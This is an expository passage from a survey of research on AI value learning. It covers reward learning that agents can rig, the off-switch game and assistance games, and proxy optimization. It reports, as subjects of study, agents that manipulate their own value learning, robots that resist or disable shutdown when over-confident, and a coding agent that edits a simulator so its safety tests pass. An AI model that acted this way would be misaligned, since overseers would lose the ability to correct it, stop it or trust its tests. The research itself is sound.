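London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a similar theorem for an agent that gets a clearer view of its own values. They use Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's framework, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. Every proposition has a probability and a utility, and its utility is an average over the ways it could be true. "Fund a mix of treatment and prevention" therefore has a utility even if the agent hasn't thought about which mix. The agent *refines* an act by splitting it into more specific versions that it hadn't considered and evaluating each one.

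The agent doesn't know in advance how these evaluations will turn out. But London and Mohseni require its expectations to satisfy the *Refinement Reflection Principle*:

$$U_0(A)=\mathbb E\big[\,q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\,\big].$$

Here $U_0(A)$ is the current utility of act $A$, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities the agent will assign to its two versions after reflection. The agent will then assign probability $q$ to the possibility that doing $A$ means doing the first version. In other words, an agent that expects to value an act more highly after thinking about it should value it more highly now. London and Mohseni also assume there is no chance that $u_1$ equals $u_2$.

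Given these assumptions, refining one of the agent's best acts always raises the expected utility of its best option, because the agent can pick the better version, and the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than a weighted average of them.

Suppose the mix is the agent's best option, with a utility of 6, and its two versions are equally likely. The agent thinks it is equally likely to find, after reflecting, that the versions are worth 9 and 5 or that they are worth 6 and 4. Their average is then 7 or 5, so the mix is worth 6 now, as the principle requires. But after reflecting, the agent will choose the better version, worth 9 or 6, so it expects to get 7.5.

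If each round of reflection involves some loss and brings a smaller expected gain than the last, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than the loss. With expected gains of 1.5, 0.7 and 0.3 and a loss of 0.5 per round, it should stop after two rounds.

The gain here comes from choosing between versions of an act, so the theorem is partly about discovering options. Learning that T1 was correct would leave the agent's options unchanged, and Good's theorem already covers that case. The reflection principle also excludes agents that expect their own thinking to mislead them, such as those that tend to convince themselves of whatever is convenient.

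Reflection might also reveal a version of an option that is best on every value function, perhaps a vaccination program that helps the worst off now and also protects future people. The agent could then choose it without needing an exchange rate between the value functions. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has a positive probability of revealing such an option, but only if the agent already considered that discovery possible.

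In their main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange, and both claim it. At first they see only two options, dividing the orange or fighting over it. Whatever one gains the other seems to lose, and neither thinks dividing it is any better than fighting. Then they consider why they want it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker mainly wants the rind, to flavor pastries. Giving the fruit to the arborist and the rind to the baker is better for both than the division they first imagined.

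Suppose the arborist values the fruit at 9 and the rind at 1, and the baker values them at 1 and 9. If they cut the orange in half, each gets 5, but if the arborist takes the fruit and the baker takes the rind, each gets 9. Both gain, so we don't need to compare the arborist's units with the baker's.

London and Mohseni generalize the example in two ways. First, if one player in a simple zero-sum game refines an act, both players' expected payoffs rise in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, though the players might not reach that equilibrium. This result requires the two players' payoffs to change independently. In chess, any newly discovered move that helps one player hurts the other, so refinement can't help both. Second, if two people bargain over something and agree on the Nash solution, both expect to gain from refining it, as long as there is some chance that they weight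 its parts differently.

### When an agent can steer its own learning

These theorems about a single agent assume that deciding to gather evidence doesn't change the probabilities of what the evidence is about. This assumption can fail for an agent that learns its values, because asking a question may affect which values it ends up with.

Armstrong illustrates this with an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before choosing. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which has an expected value of $0.5\times3=1.5$. If it asks, it will act on the answer.

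An agent that judges its future actions by its current credences will expect only $0.5\times(0.5\times1)+0.5\times(0.5\times3)=1$ from asking, so it won't ask. This is a mistake, because the agent will be certain of its values once it has the answer. Dewey's formula avoids the mistake by using the credences the agent would have in each possible future, which makes asking worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$, so the agent asks.

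Now suppose the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake." Asking is worth 1, because it will lead to one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5 if the agent's credences stay at 50% until it hears the answer, so the agent avoids asking. If cakes were easier to produce than deaths, it would even give up some value to ask.

Armstrong's first remedy is *conservation of expected ethics*, which requires that no action change the agent's expected future credence in any value function. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must then already believe that cake is right. But this condition doesn't always stop the agent from avoiding the question. Suppose the agent will find out later whether it can make three cakes and one death or one cake and three deaths, and that asking will get the reply "the right option is the harder one." Its expected credence in cake is 50% whether it asks or not,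 so the condition is met. It still prefers not to ask, because asking has an expected value of 1 (one of the right item), while not asking has an expected value of 1.5 (a 50% chance that the three items it makes are the right ones). To prevent this, the condition must hold given any fact the agent might learn. Armstrong acknowledges that this may be too strict to be useful, and doesn't know how to build such an agent in general.

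Another remedy is to compensate the agent for any change in its values. Suppose it expects to score 10 on its present utility function if it keeps that function, and 4 on a new function if it switches. Its designers add a constant of 6 to the new function, so it expects 10 either way and has no reason to encourage or resist the switch. But it also has no reason to learn, and it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain on its present values.

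### Learning processes that cannot be rigged

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give general conditions for learning without manipulation. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions $R$ given a complete history $h$. Such a process is *uninfluenceable* if some facts about the environment determine which reward function is correct, and the agent's actions only help it discover those facts. Formally, if $\mu$ is a possible environment, there must be probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ for which

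$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

A weaker condition is that the process is *unriggable*, meaning that the agent's actions can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

In their example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. The process is the same in each row below, but the child's beliefs about its parents differ:

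| The child's beliefs | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

In the last case, the child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. Suppose the banker's reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1, but asking the mother costs 1 under either function:

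| | Banker's reward function | Doctor's reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher in both columns. But asking the mother makes the banker's reward function correct, while asking the father makes the doctor's correct. The child therefore compares 9 for asking the mother with 1 for asking the father, and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of loss, either with its own reward functions or after some relabeling of them.

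An unriggable process can still cause problems. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The process is unriggable because the probability that white's victory is the goal is one half either way. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward.

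Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a grid with separate squares for each parent, a pile of money and a stethoscope. When both parents would say "doctor," the agent with a riggable learning process learned not to ask them. It took the money, expecting a reward of 4.9 because it still gave each career a probability of one half. Its true reward was −0.1, while an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process earned 0.9.

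Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having it depend on what would have happened without the agent's interference. For example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour can write its own and put it there. It gains nothing by doing this if the instruction refers to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on. But designers have to specify the process carefully in advance. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

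### Deferring to someone who knows

In an *assistance game*, the agent and a person share one reward function, but only the person knows it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the two take turns acting and the agent updates its beliefs about the reward after watching what the person does.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyzed a simple case. A robot has a plan with an unknown utility $U$ for the person. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. A person who never makes mistakes will stop the plan exactly when $U$ is negative. The robot's incentive to defer, compared with its best alternative, is then

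$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb E[\max(U,0)],\ \mathbb E[\max(-U,0)]\big\},$$

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This is Good's theorem again, with the person's decision as the free information.

Suppose that the plan is worth 10 if it's good and −20 if it's bad:

| Robot's credence that the plan is good | Act immediately | Defer to someone who makes no mistakes | Defer to someone who is wrong 5% of the time |
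|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

As the robot becomes more confident, the advantage of deferring to a perfect judge falls from 4 to 0.2. If the judge is sometimes wrong, the robot prefers to act on its own once its credence is above about 0.974. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think acting without deferring is sometimes right, since a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off.

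But the incentive depends on how confident the robot is, whether or not the evidence supports that confidence. If a robot is 99% sure of its plans when only 80% of them are good, it will bypass the person and average 4 when it could have had 7.4. Making the robot extremely uncertain isn't a good solution, because it would be much less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

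The exchange rate matters here too, because the 10 and the −20 may come from different value functions. With a perfect judge, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the exchange rate. But with the fallible judge, changing −20 to −200 makes a robot with a credence of 0.99 defer again, since deferring is then worth 9.3 and acting is worth 7.9.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot learns the person's utilities from their messages. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not sufficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information could disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues (2025)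 found that even an agent with the right goals may resist being switched off if it has private information.

Deferring can also make outcomes worse. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people make mistakes, an agent that works out what they want can serve them better than one that follows their orders. For agents based on language models, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends deferring when the agent's expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus whatever is lost by asking. Under this rule, high uncertainty isn't a reason to defer to someone who knows no more than the agent does.

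Assistance games are hard to solve when there are many possible goals, but *The Oversight Game* reports that the AssistanceZero method has worked in the video game Minecraft with over $10^{400}$ of them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preferences can change between rounds, so the assistant can't rely on what it learned before.

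### Optimizing a fixed proxy

An agent that stops learning acts on one fixed reward function, even if that function is an average over many candidates. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when a very capable agent maximizes a fixed *proxy*, a reward function that only approximates the true one. In one example, a coding agent manages an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout.

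They compare two baselines. An agent that acts without knowing anything about its environment will be useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. An agent that knows its environment well and maximizes an arbitrary reward function could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between these baselines. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least

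$$\frac1p\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right]$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here $b$ is slightly above the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary function, and $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could expect to bring about any particular outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because most outcomes aren't achievable, so the designer has to identify many safe ones.

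If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. This is feasible, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about another. T2 doesn't fit this assumption because its formula, total healthy years, applies to every outcome. An extension of the theorem allows outcomes within a group to share the same reward, but it still assumes that the groups' rewards are independent. The bound therefore applies to values with little structure, and how well it describes human values depends on how far those values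 generalize across outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a little information about the true reward can be useful if the agent optimizes weakly enough. An agent that keeps learning what people want might do better without this restriction, but they leave open when such learning would prevent a catastrophe.

### What learning converges to

Continued learning has limits too. For two value functions $U_1$ and $U_2$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

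$$\frac{P(U_1\mid D)}{P(U_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(U_1)}{P(U_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid U_1)}{P(D\mid U_2)}.$$

If both functions always give the data the same probability, the last fraction is 1 and the ratio of credences never changes. More data of the same kind can therefore at best narrow the candidates to a set whose members all give such data the same probability. For example, if the agent can't use the data to distinguish T3 from T3 divided by ten, and it starts with equal credence in the two, its credences in them will still be equal after a million observations. Its choice between B and C may then always depend on its initial credences. This kind of uncertainty also gives the agent no reason to defer, unless the person's decision would reveal something that the other data don't.

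Even this much requires the true function to be among the candidates. If it isn't, the agent will usually become confident in whichever candidate predicts the data best. Suppose an official values A at 0.4 more than B, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta=1$. The official then picks A about 60% of the time. The agent has only two candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted rate of choosing A |
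|---|---|
| A is better by 2 | 88% |
| B is better by 0.2 | 45% |

After 100 choices, 60 of them for A, the odds in favor of the second candidate have grown by a factor of more than a billion. The agent is now almost certain, wrongly, that the official prefers B, and it sees almost no value in asking again. The ratio of credences only compares the candidates with each other. A system that also checked how well its best candidate fits the data could notice that this candidate predicts A 45% of the time, while the official chose A 60% of the time.

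Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid learning people's goals at all, partly because preferences change and data can't fully identify them. Their agent instead tries to preserve people's ability to achieve many possible goals. For each person it computes

$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta},$$

where $V(g)$ is the person's probability of achieving goal $g$ if they try, and $\zeta$ is a number greater than 1 that rewards reliability. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has a power of 1. With $\zeta=2$, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a power of 0.

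Probabilities have the same scale for everyone, so the agent doesn't need to compare how strongly people feel. But the designers still have to decide what counts as one goal. For example, a traveler who can reach either of two cities has a power of 1 if each city counts as one goal, or about 4.3 if each city's ten districts count as separate goals.
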